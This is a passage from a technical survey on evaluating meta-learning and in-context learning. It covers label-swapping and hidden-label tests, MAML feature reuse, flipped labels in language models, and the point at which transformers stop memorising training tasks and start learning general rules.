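| METTA, 2026 | trial and error, goal visible | over 50 | over 50 |
| MetaBFM, 2026 | trial and error, one mode of the agent | – | near 0 |

The highest scores come from the tests that give the robot the most help, so they are weak evidence that robots have become better at learning new skills by trial and error. MetaBFM's low score on the five new families is informative because, with suitable settings, the same agent's success on the 45 families it had trained on rose steadily over 25 runs, although it had practised with only two runs per task in training. No setting helped on the new families. The agent was clearly using its experience during the test, but apparently only to work out which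 familiar kind of task it was facing.

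## How can one tell whether a model used the examples it was given?

Researchers can test whether a system used its support set by changing the set and checking whether the score changes. They can leave the examples out, vary their number, or hide or swap their labels. An ordinary average over held-out episodes includes none of these comparisons, so systems that work in different ways can get the same average.

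### Three ways to score 80%

Suppose three systems name birds in 5-way 5-shot episodes, and each gets 80% right. The labels are the real names of the species, so stored knowledge can help. The first system was trained on these species and ignores the support set. The second was not, but its features place photographs of the same species close together, so it needs the support set only to learn which name belongs to which group. The third has features that mix plumage with pose and background, and it uses the support set to learn which differences matter. The invented figures below are percentages of correct answers.

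| System | Usual test | No examples | One example per species | Labels hidden | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 5 |
| Good features | 80 | 20 | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Learning from labels | 80 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 80 |

The testers hide the labels by giving the system the support photographs without names, letting it sort them into groups, and naming the groups afterwards. They swap the names by reassigning all five so that no species keeps its own, then use the new names for the whole episode and count only those as correct. The recall system keeps giving the old names, so it is right only when one of its mistakes happens to match the new name. This happens in about a quarter of the 20% of cases it used to get wrong, or about 5% of all cases.

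Leaving out the examples or swapping the names identifies the recall system but doesn't distinguish the other two. Hiding the labels separates those two, but that test alone doesn't distinguish recall from good features. The effect of extra examples is only weak evidence, because a system with good features also improves when it can average over several photographs. Real systems usually combine all three ways of getting answers, so their results tend to fall between these rows.

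### Accuracy before and after the examples

The *within-episode gain* is the accuracy after seeing the support examples minus the accuracy before seeing any:

$$g = \bar a_K - \bar a_0$$

Here $\bar a_K$ is the mean accuracy with $K$ examples per class and $\bar a_0$ the mean accuracy with none. Researchers get $\bar a_0$ for MAML by testing the starting weights, and for a language model by leaving the examples out of the input. A prototypical network has no prototypes without a support set, so its $\bar a_0$ is chance accuracy.

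Yin and colleagues used this comparison to diagnose memorisation in their fixed-label version of Omniglot, where plain MAML solved nearly all its training tasks before adapting. With meta-regularization, MAML's accuracy was at chance before adapting and close to 100% afterwards. Researchers can run this check on the training tasks, before any meta-test.

A large gain from adapting on the training tasks doesn't guarantee success on new ones. With fixed labels and five examples per class on miniImageNet, MAML's accuracy on the training tasks rose from 21.0%, near chance, to almost 100% after adapting. On new classes it scored 41.6%, compared with 51.0% for the nearest-neighbour baseline. MAML had relied on its support sets during training, but in a way that didn't carry over to new classes, which fits the description of learner overfitting.

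On new tasks, the gain from the examples is informative only if the labels have meanings the system could have stored. When class numbers are shuffled, every system scores at chance without the examples, so the gain in a 5-way episode is the usual score minus 20 percentage points.

One can also track accuracy example by example. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) showed networks 50 Omniglot drawings of five new characters, one at a time. The networks had to label each drawing and received its correct label with the next drawing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers the first time a character appeared, the second time, and so on.

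| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with an external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 24.4 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Feedforward network | 24.4 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| People | 34.5 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The feedforward network can't learn within an episode, and its accuracy stayed near 20%. The network with an external memory improved most after a single labelled drawing. People did worse than the memory network, but they weren't allowed to look back at earlier drawings, so the test partly measured their memory.

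The first column is above chance for people and for the best network because both could make educated guesses. If a drawing resembles none of the earlier characters, its label is probably one that hasn't appeared yet. Someone who always recognised a new character and guessed among the unused labels would be right 1/5 of the time on the first character, 1/4 on the second, 1/3 on the third, 1/2 on the fourth and always on the fifth, which averages 46%. The first drawing of the whole episode gives a clean "before" score, but the first appearance of a later character doesn't, since the system may already have learned from other characters. Santoro and colleagues also ran episodes with up to 15 characters and 3,125 possible labels, which made ruling out used labels practically useless.

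A rising curve shows that the system is using information from the episode, but it may be using that information only to identify which familiar task it is facing. MetaBFM, the robot agent that improved over 25 runs on its training families but failed on new ones, probably did this.

### Solving few-shot benchmarks with the labels hidden

Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, asked how well a system can do without being told which support image has which label. In their example, people who can't read Mongolian can still sort eight drawings of Mongolian letters into three groups, one for each letter, because they already know what it means to group by character. If the pictures were instead shapes that differed in outline, colour and border, nobody could tell which property defined the classes without seeing some labels.

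Their method, Centroid Networks, is a prototypical network with a different procedure at test time:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, with labels.
2. In a test episode, compute the features of the support images and hide their labels.
3. Sort the images into as many groups as there are classes.
4. Match the groups to the class labels.
5. Assign each query to the nearest group centre, and compare the result with the true label.

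The sorting step is a variant of K-means, a standard clustering method that alternates between assigning points to centres and moving each centre to the average of its points. For $M$ support images and $N$ classes, it looks for centres $c_j$ and assignments $p_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_i) - c_j\rVert^2 - \gamma H(p), \qquad \sum_j p_{ij} = \frac{1}{M},\quad \sum_i p_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}$$

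The first term makes the groups compact. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the assignments, which is higher when each image is spread over several centres. $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours this spreading. The last condition gives every centre an equal share of the images.

The groups come out in an arbitrary order, so group 2 may contain the pictures of class 5. The matching step tries to undo this. If $g_i$ is the group of support image $i$ and $y_i$ its true label, the step picks the one-to-one renaming of groups

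$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\sigma(g_i) = y_i\right]$$

that agrees with the most support labels. It doesn't use the query labels.

The table compares Centroid Networks with prototypical networks that received the labels. All episodes have five examples per class, and all are 5-way except where marked. The CUB benchmark consists of photographs of 200 bird species.

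| Test | Labels hidden | Labels shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 99.1 | 99.7 | 0.6 |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 98.1 | 98.9 | 0.8 |
| miniImageNet | 69.86 | 80.53 | 10.7 |
| tieredImageNet | 75.36 | 84.03 | 8.7 |
| Birds, after training on other birds | 66.13 | 75.33 | 9.2 |
| Birds, after training on miniImageNet | 47.01 | 62.52 | 15.5 |
| The same, with a larger network | 44.62 | 61.38 | 16.8 |

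On Omniglot, hiding the labels lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is too simple to test whether a system adapts to new tasks, even with shuffled class numbers. Every episode requires grouping drawings by character, so a network can learn in training what makes two drawings the same character and apply that in every episode. On tieredImageNet, the method without labels even beat an older prototypical network that had them and scored 72.69%, because better features improved accuracy more than the labels did.

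Labels matter more on unfamiliar kinds of image. The cleanest comparison is between the two bird results with the same small network. The network without labels kept 83% of the labelled network's lead over chance after training on other birds, but 64% after training on miniImageNet. If a network has never had to distinguish bird species, its features presumably group photographs partly by other properties, and labels help to correct this.

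The evidence from Meta-Dataset is more ambiguous. Networks trained only on ImageNet photographs lost 17 to 30 points when the labels were hidden, depending on the source of the test images. But they lost 18 points even on new classes from ImageNet, so unfamiliar images can't be the only reason for the drop. The numbers of classes and examples vary between Meta-Dataset episodes, which probably makes grouping harder in general.

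#### How much information does the matching step use?

The method still uses some label information, because the matching step relies on the true support labels. Some step like this is unavoidable, since nothing in a picture shows that its class is number 3. The objection is that the testers nevertheless call the method "no labels."

The matching step chooses one of the $5! = 120$ ways to name five groups, which takes about 6.9 bits. There are about $6.2 \times 10^{14}$ ways to sort 25 images into five labelled classes of five, so the full set of labels contains about 49 bits. The matching step therefore supplies at most a seventh of the label information, and the network has to recover the rest from the images. With one example per class, however, each group would be a single image, and naming the groups would restore every label. The check therefore needs several examples per class, and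 the Omniglot result is not direct evidence about 1-shot episodes.

The method also receives the number of classes and the size of each group, which may matter more. When Huang and colleagues replaced their clustering step with ordinary K-means, which doesn't enforce equal groups, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 85.2% on 5-way Omniglot and from 54.8% to 39.4% on miniImageNet with a small network. They suggest that the equal sizes help, but also that their version may find better groups, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Someone with unlabelled photographs would not usually know that there are exactly five of each kind.

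More exactly, a system can score 99.1% on Omniglot if it is given the number of drawings per character and someone labels the groups it forms. This is still strong evidence that the benchmark requires little learning from labels, but it isn't evidence that any particular system ignores them. An ordinary prototypical network, for example, uses every support label to compute its averages, even if it could have scored nearly as well without them.

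Omniglot is harder when all the characters come from one alphabet. Huang and colleagues also had their method sort drawings from alphabets not used in training, with 20 to 47 characters at a time, and it placed 86.8% of the drawings correctly. For this test, they named the groups using the labels of the same drawings they were scoring, which is more generous than the procedure above.

### Does MAML adapt its features or reuse them?

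One can also look inside a network to see what the support examples change. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) did this for MAML in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* They distinguished the network's *head*, its last layer, from its *body*, the earlier layers that compute features. The head has to change in every episode because the numbers assigned to the classes change. They asked whether the body also changes in a useful way, which they call rapid learning, or stays much the same, which they call feature reuse.

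They trained networks with MAML as usual, then stopped the body from adapting at test time. They also tried two simpler methods. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") adapts only the head, in both training and testing. NIL ("no inner loop") takes a network trained with ANIL, removes its head, and labels each query by comparing its features with those of the support examples. The table gives accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet.

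| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, all layers adapt | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| MAML, only the head adapts at test time | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| ANIL | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| NIL | 48.0 | 62.2 |

Adapting the body added 0.6 points with one example per class and 2.1 with five. The body's activations changed little during adaptation. Their similarity before and after was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the head's was below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training. ANIL also did at least as well as MAML on three simple reinforcement-learning problems and was about four times as fast at test time.

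Raghu and colleagues suspect that other meta-learners work in much the same way. They point out that matching networks' accuracy on miniImageNet rose only from 41.2% to 44.2% when the features of each picture could depend on the rest of the support set.

MAML still uses the support set, and even NIL needs labelled support examples to compare with the queries. But on miniImageNet, MAML is closer to the bird system with good features than to the one that uses the labels to work out which differences matter.

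Defenders of meta-learning can reply that good features are a useful thing to learn, and that meta-training is what produced them. Another experiment by Raghu and colleagues supports this reply. They kept the NIL procedure the same and changed only how the network had acquired its features:

| Training | 1-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4 |
| ANIL | 48.0 |
| Ordinary classification of all training classes | 39.7 |
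| None (random weights) | 32.9 |
| All tasks at once, with no adaptation | 26.5 |

Training on all tasks without adaptation was worse than no training at all, presumably because one fixed output layer can't fit tasks whose class numbers conflict. With MAML or ANIL, the head adapts to the arbitrary numbering of each episode, so the body can learn what the tasks have in common. Adaptation may therefore matter more in training, where it shapes the features, than at test time.

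*MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) makes this argument mathematically for a simplified setting in which all tasks depend on the same true features. It proves that the distance between the learned features and the true ones shrinks at least geometrically, with $\mathrm{dist}_t \le \rho^{\,t-1}$ after $t$ steps for some $\rho$ below 1. The proof requires the adapted heads to differ enough from task to task.

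The reply doesn't show that meta-training gives the best features. Meta-training's 8.7-point lead over ordinary classification comes from a small network with four convolutional layers. Larger classifiers often did better than meta-learners in the comparisons by Dumoulin and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues started most of their own networks from an ordinary classifier.

How much MAML reuses its features also depends on the benchmark. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) describes purpose-built tasks on which MAML's features changed significantly more during adaptation than on miniImageNet. *Meta-ticket* (2022) notes that BOIL, a variant that adapts the body but not the head, outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test datasets differ from the training dataset. Reusing features works well when the new classes differ from one another in familiar ways, but a system that can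 change its features has an advantage when the differences are unfamiliar. This is consistent with the larger effect of hidden labels on unfamiliar images.

### Swapped labels in language models

Prototypical and matching networks pass the label-swapping check automatically because they copy their labels from the support set. Even the random-weight network in the last table would follow any new numbering. The check is more useful for language models, which have stored meanings for words like "positive" and "negative".

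*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes two tests that change the examples' labels. In *label randomisation*, the testers give the examples random labels but still count the true answer as correct. If accuracy hardly falls, the model wasn't relying on the labels. In *label flipping*, the testers swap the labels consistently, for instance by marking every good review "negative", and see whether the model answers by the new rule.

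In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) flipped the labels in the examples given to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave the true answer. SST-2 consists of film reviews, and the QQP task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Data | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
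|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| QQP | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight datasets | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On SST-2, replacing correct labels with flipped ones lowered the model's accuracy by 45 points, so the labels strongly influenced its answers. The within-episode gain is only 2.1 points because it doesn't reflect this influence when the labels agree with what the model would have answered anyway.

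On QQP, by contrast, the gain is 38 points, but the model kept most of it when all the labels were wrong. The examples must have helped in a way that didn't depend on correct labels, perhaps by making clear what kind of comparison the task required. So the size of the gain alone doesn't prove whether a model ignored its examples or learned the rule connecting inputs to labels.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't adopt flipped meanings, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate doesn't support the conclusion, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. The two always differ, so no model could score above zero. The share of answers that matched the flipped labels is more informative. On SST-2 it rose from just under 10% with no examples to 52.6% with eight, about halfway to fully following the new rule.

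This helps explain why *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. All the models it covers, including some with just over a billion weights, learned flipped labels to some extent on tasks about the content of a given text, and improved with more examples. But the paper counts any improvement over the score without examples as learning, and a model can improve a great deal and still be wrong half the time.

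#### Copying labels without learning a rule

A model can also react strongly to the labels without learning any rule from them. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were a balanced mix. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, chose "dog" 86% of the time with balanced labels, 0% when all eight were "cat", and 42% when one of the eight was "dog".

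Eight identical labels might mean that the answer is always "cat", which would justify the models' responses. Liu therefore also tried labels drawn at random from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", leaving no rule to find. Four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on these five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog". They had picked up which words could serve as labels, but nothing about which animal went with which word.

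The stored answer was still in the network. When Liu read out the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B during the all-"cat" test, layers 9 to 11 of 16 favoured the right answer almost every time, but by layer 14 the readout favoured the label in the examples. Accuracy can therefore fall after a change of labels without any learning, so testers also have to check that the answers follow the new labels on queries from every class.

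#### The same model at different points in training

A model's result on a label-flipping test can change during training even when its ordinary scores don't. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, with 7 to 70 billion weights, using copies saved at many points in training. They flipped the labels in eight datasets on sentiment and topics, and gave the models 24 to 100 examples, far more than Krishna Kumar did.

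Accuracy was high and steady when the labels were correct. When the labels were flipped, the models switched back and forth between following the labels in their input and using the usual meanings, from one copy to a slightly later one. Larger models followed the examples more often. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, small models consistently used the stored meanings, while large models often used the flipped ones.

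Wen and colleagues checked whether this was noise. They averaged over four random choices of examples and found the same switching when they measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. One further training step on an OLMo3 copy made almost no difference to its results, so the switches don't come from individual steps. They propose that general procedures and simpler patterns compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which wins. In a small experiment on a related arithmetic test, they steered the outcome by choosing the data for further training, which fits this explanation.

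That arithmetic test detects the reverse mistake, in which a model follows its examples too literally. The answers to the example sums are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the final sum breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B got 81% of the final sums right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Results on one dataset also poorly predict results on another. Across the saved copies, success with flipped labels on SST-2 correlated at only 0.43 with success on IMDB, though both datasets are about the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was close to zero. Results on one dataset's reviews agreed closely with results on paraphrases of them, so the low correlations probably reflect real differences in how the model treats each kind of text.

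## When does training produce a learner instead of a store of known tasks?

A meta-learner can simply store ten training tasks, but storing ten thousand is harder, and at some point learning each task from its examples should become easier than storing them all. Since 2022, researchers have looked for that point by training small transformers on different numbers of tasks, then testing each network on both its training tasks and new ones.

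### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

Kirsch and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. Thousands of suitable image datasets didn't exist, so they made their own tasks from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. For each task they drew a random matrix $A$ and a random renumbering $\rho$ of the ten classes, and replaced every image $x$ and label $y$ as follows:

$$(x, y) \;\to\; (Ax,\ \rho(y))$$

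Each task's matrix mixes all the pixels together, so a picture looks like noise to a person, though similar pictures usually stay similar. Each task keeps the same matrix and label numbering throughout training, so a network can memorise a short list of tasks. It couldn't do this if the labels were shuffled in every episode.

The transformer read rows of 100 labelled images and predicted each label before seeing it. Kirsch and colleagues measured the within-episode gain as accuracy on the last image of a row minus accuracy on the first. All the test images were new, even in tests on known tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks went through three phases:

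| Phase | Known tasks | New MNIST tasks | New tasks from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising tasks | accurate from the start, no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Identifying known tasks | gain | no gain | no gain |
| Learning new tasks | gain | gain | gain |

In the memorising phase, the network recognises the task from the scrambled query alone. In the identification phase, it has still stored the tasks but needs some examples to identify the current one. The network learned new tasks only when it was large enough and had been trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

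Kirsch and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier, which sees one image at a time and no examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as expected if each weight can store a fixed amount. Transformers above a certain size could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks.

The learning carried over to other kinds of image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 100th image of a sequence. Every method except the classifier trained from scratch was meta-trained only on MNIST tasks. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, KMNIST Japanese characters, CIFAR-10 small photographs and SVHN house numbers. "Random" means ten noise patterns with random labels. VSML is a grid of small recurrent networks that share their weights, a design meant to help it generalise.

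| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | Random | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained from scratch | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 100 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 99.8 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 100 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 58.7 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 19.4 | 14.6 |

A transformer trained only on scrambled digits got 62% on clothing, where chance is about 10%. It can't have stored anything about clothing, so it must have learned from the 99 examples. The perfect score on random patterns is less impressive because each pattern appears about ten times in a row, so a system only has to detect the repeat and copy its label.

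The comparison slightly favors the transformer, because the classifier trained from scratch took only one gradient step per example. The transformer did poorly on photographs because scrambling the pixels had prevented it from learning any visual features, and 99 examples are too few to learn them from. When the researchers passed the photographs through a network trained on ImageNet before scrambling, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%.

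### A stored task can look like a learned one

A tester who holds out images but not tasks would mistake a network in the identification phase for a learner. Suppose the network has stored 4,096 tasks. Picking one of them takes 12 bits, and a label with ten possible values can supply up to 3.3 bits, so four examples could in principle be enough. Accuracy would climb steeply over the first few images and then stay high, as it would for an excellent learner.

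Leaving out the examples or varying their number wouldn't reveal the problem, because the network uses them. Renumbering the classes would reveal it, but only because a renumbered task is a new task.

On known tasks, a network that only identifies which task it has been given may even look better than one that learns. Choosing from a list of known tasks takes less information than working out an unfamiliar one, so the network that identifies tasks needs fewer examples to do well. Someone who compared the two networks only on known tasks could easily prefer the one that can't learn new tasks.

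### Two ideal predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem simple enough that they could calculate what a perfect memoriser and a perfect learner would each predict. A task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. Each input $x$ is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is $y = w^\top x$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer reads a sequence of up to 16 inputs and predicts each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs.

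The researchers drew $M$ training tasks, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, from a standard normal distribution. Each training row used one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the rows. To test it on new tasks, they drew new values of $w$ from the same distribution.

The best possible predictor for someone who knows that the task is on the training list is a weighted average of the listed tasks:

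$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = p_1 w^{(1)} + \dots + p_M w^{(M)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the squared error of task $i$, $(y - w^{(i)\top}x)^2$, summed over the examples seen so far, and $p_i$ is the probability that task $i$ produced those examples. A listed task that fits the examples better gets more weight.

For someone who knows only that tasks come from the normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, which finds the best fit to the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero:

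$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, $y$ contains their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Both predictors multiply their estimate of $w$ by the new input.

A made-up case with a single number per task shows the difference. Suppose the training list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and every example has $x = 1$ and no noise, although the predictors still allow for noise. Their estimates of the slope are:

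| True slope | Examples | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (on the list) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (on the list) | 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 (new) | 1 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 (new) | 16 | 1.00 | 1.48 |

The memorising predictor identifies the known slope correctly after one example. For the new slope, extra examples only increase the probability it assigns to the nearest slope on its list.

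Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each ideal predictor. This gives a tester more information than a score, because it shows which predictor the transformer resembles as well as how often it goes wrong.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on known tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression.

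The researchers then kept the list fixed and trained on two or four times as many rows. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the network less like ridge regression. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and extra training then made the network more like ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, a standard run already included each task about 3,900 times.

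This is surprising because the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss. At that list length, it still did much worse on new tasks than ridge regression, so the two predictors still differed. The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of $w$, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32. The list a memoriser would need to cover the possible tasks equally well grows exponentially with the length of $w$.

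### Generalisation that fades

Below the threshold, a smaller transformer's distance from ridge regression first shrank during training, then grew again as the network approached the memorising predictor. The turning point came at a training step roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, so four times as many tasks about doubled the time to reach it.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern in classification. Earlier researchers had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. With much longer training in the same setting, in-context learning disappeared while the training loss kept falling. The network came to rely on stored labels instead, even though it could have solved every training sequence from the examples in that sequence.

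A good explanation has to cover why networks with enough training tasks generalise even though memorising would lower their training loss, and why networks with fewer tasks may generalise for a while and then stop.

### Storage, speed and simplicity

Limited capacity is the simplest explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. A network that can't store all its training tasks has to learn a general rule. Consistent with this, Raventós and colleagues found that making a small transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks needed for generalisation. But widening their larger transformer made no difference. They also blurred the memorising predictor's list of tasks to test whether the transformer might just be storing its tasks imprecisely. Even with the best amount of blur, the predictor did worse on new tasks than the transformer. Capacity also can't explain fading, since a network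 that ends up memorising its tasks must have had room for them.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, proposed instead that the outcome depends on how quickly a network learns to memorize and how quickly it learns to generalize. They trained a one-layer transformer on $K$ items, each with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$. The network read 100 labelled items and then had to label a repeat of one of them. It could either recall the stored label or find the matching item among the 100 and copy its label. They measured copying on items that were not in the training set, and recall on training items that had no match in the sequence.

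Networks with far fewer than about 10,000 items recalled, and those with far more copied. Near the threshold, some runs ended up recalling and others copying, with almost nothing in between. (Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar split at around 6,000 tasks.)

In a simplified version of the network, the prediction is the sum of a recall part and a copying part. If $\beta$ is how sharply the copying part focuses on the matching item, $w$ is how much weight it gives that item's label, and $N$ is the number of examples, then early in training

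$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

The quantity $c_1$ is the average probability that the recall part gives to the wrong label. As recall improves, $c_1$ shrinks, so the copying part learns more slowly and may never form. Longer lists slow the learning of recall, which gives copying time to form first. Because of the exponential, copying improves slowly at first and then quickly, and small differences in the starting weights can determine which part forms first. The model also reproduces fading, but only when training penalises large weights more heavily in the copying part than in the recall part.

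Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same behaviour as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's output as a mixture of the memorising and generalising predictors. The share of the memorising one is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $n$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data of each predictor into the smallest file they could. The memorising predictor's file contains every training task, so $\Delta K$ grows with the number of tasks. The network follows the general rule early in training, when complexity matters more than fit, and shifts towards memorising later,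 as the better fit comes to matter more.

This formula, with three fitted constants, closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three kinds of problem, across many list lengths and stages of training. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. But the researchers fitted and checked it on sequences from known tasks, and left extending it to new tasks for later work.

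They also dispute a finding by Raventós and colleagues. In a problem about guessing which balls an urn contains, their networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising, even with very long lists. If this holds generally, some of the reported thresholds may partly reflect when the researchers stopped training. However, Raventós and colleagues also trained their small transformer for four times the usual length, and the threshold did not change.

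Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) brought capacity and speed together in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Reddy also co-wrote both the race and the trade-off accounts. The team trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, where each task was a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. They cut the connections inside the networks one at a time and found separate circuits for generalising and memorising.

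The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next. The memorising circuit condenses the sequence into a summary, which the later layers use to retrieve a stored table. When the researchers transplanted the summary from one sequence into another, the network predicted using the first sequence's table.

They found two thresholds:

| Training tasks | What happens | Cause |
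|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorises and never learns the full general rule | Memorising wins the race |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It generalises first and memorises later | Generalising wins the race, but there is room to store the tasks |
| More than about 7,000 | It keeps generalising | The network can't store and retrieve so many tables |

The evidence for a race is strong because the researchers could change its outcome. Slowing down the generalising circuit about doubled the lower threshold. Telling the network which task it was facing, which made memorising easier, raised the threshold tenfold. The upper threshold is less certain because the researchers extrapolated it from how long networks took to start memorising, and another method gave about 5,000.

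### Generalising on the way to memorising

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, November 2026) suggests that a network can generalise and then stop generalising without competing circuits. The paper studies the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues using kernel regression, which combines fixed features and never learns new ones. Kernel regression learns simple patterns first and needs more data to learn complicated ones.

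Turnbull and Simon broke the memorising predictor down into terms of increasing complexity and worked out the order in which kernel regression learns them:

1. It learns the average of the training tasks and uses that for every row.
2. It learns a term proportional to $\left(\sum_i y_i x_i\right)^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which estimates the task from the examples. With many examples, this comes close to ridge regression, so it works on new tasks too.
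3. It learns terms of higher degree, which pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

The error on known tasks falls throughout, while the error on new tasks falls during the second stage and rises during the third. On this account, the general rule is an unfinished version of the memorising predictor, and a network that generalises hasn't yet fully fitted its training data.

The higher terms depend on how the list of training tasks deviates from a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this in real transformers. They trained 12-layer networks on 256 tasks each and adjusted the lists to have the same mean and spread, so that they differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are compared with a normal distribution. All the networks first approached ridge regression. The one with an ordinary random list began to memorise earliest. Reducing the excess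 kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorisation, and removing it entirely kept the network generalising until training ended. Since every network had the same number of tasks, that number alone doesn't determine whether a network memorises or keeps generalising.

In a more extreme case, a network with fixed features was trained on only four tasks. Each task was a list of three numbers, and the four were chosen to spread evenly in all directions. The network generalised almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorising the tasks after a billion training rows, though in theory it eventually would.

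This helps explain an earlier calculation by Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, which subtracted the error on known tasks from the error on new ones. For a simplified transformer with long rows and plenty of data, the difference drops to zero once there are more tasks than numbers in each task. With eight numbers per task, that would mean about nine tasks instead of the 16,000 or more that Raventós and colleagues found. But as Turnbull and Simon point out, networks of this simplified type can't represent the memorising predictor. They only need enough tasks to cover every direction. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also defines diversity by the directions that tasks cover, and reports that varied training can lead to success on tasks that could not have appeared in training.

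Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. It shows that fading can happen without separate circuits, but Gibson and colleagues found such circuits in their networks and changed the outcome by interfering with them. Different problems may well lead to memorisation in different ways.

### Which checkpoint to test

A single test at the end of training can give the wrong idea of what a design can learn, because the same network might succeed on new tasks halfway through training and fail on them at the end. Two designs may also peak at different times, so testing both after the same number of steps can favour one of them.

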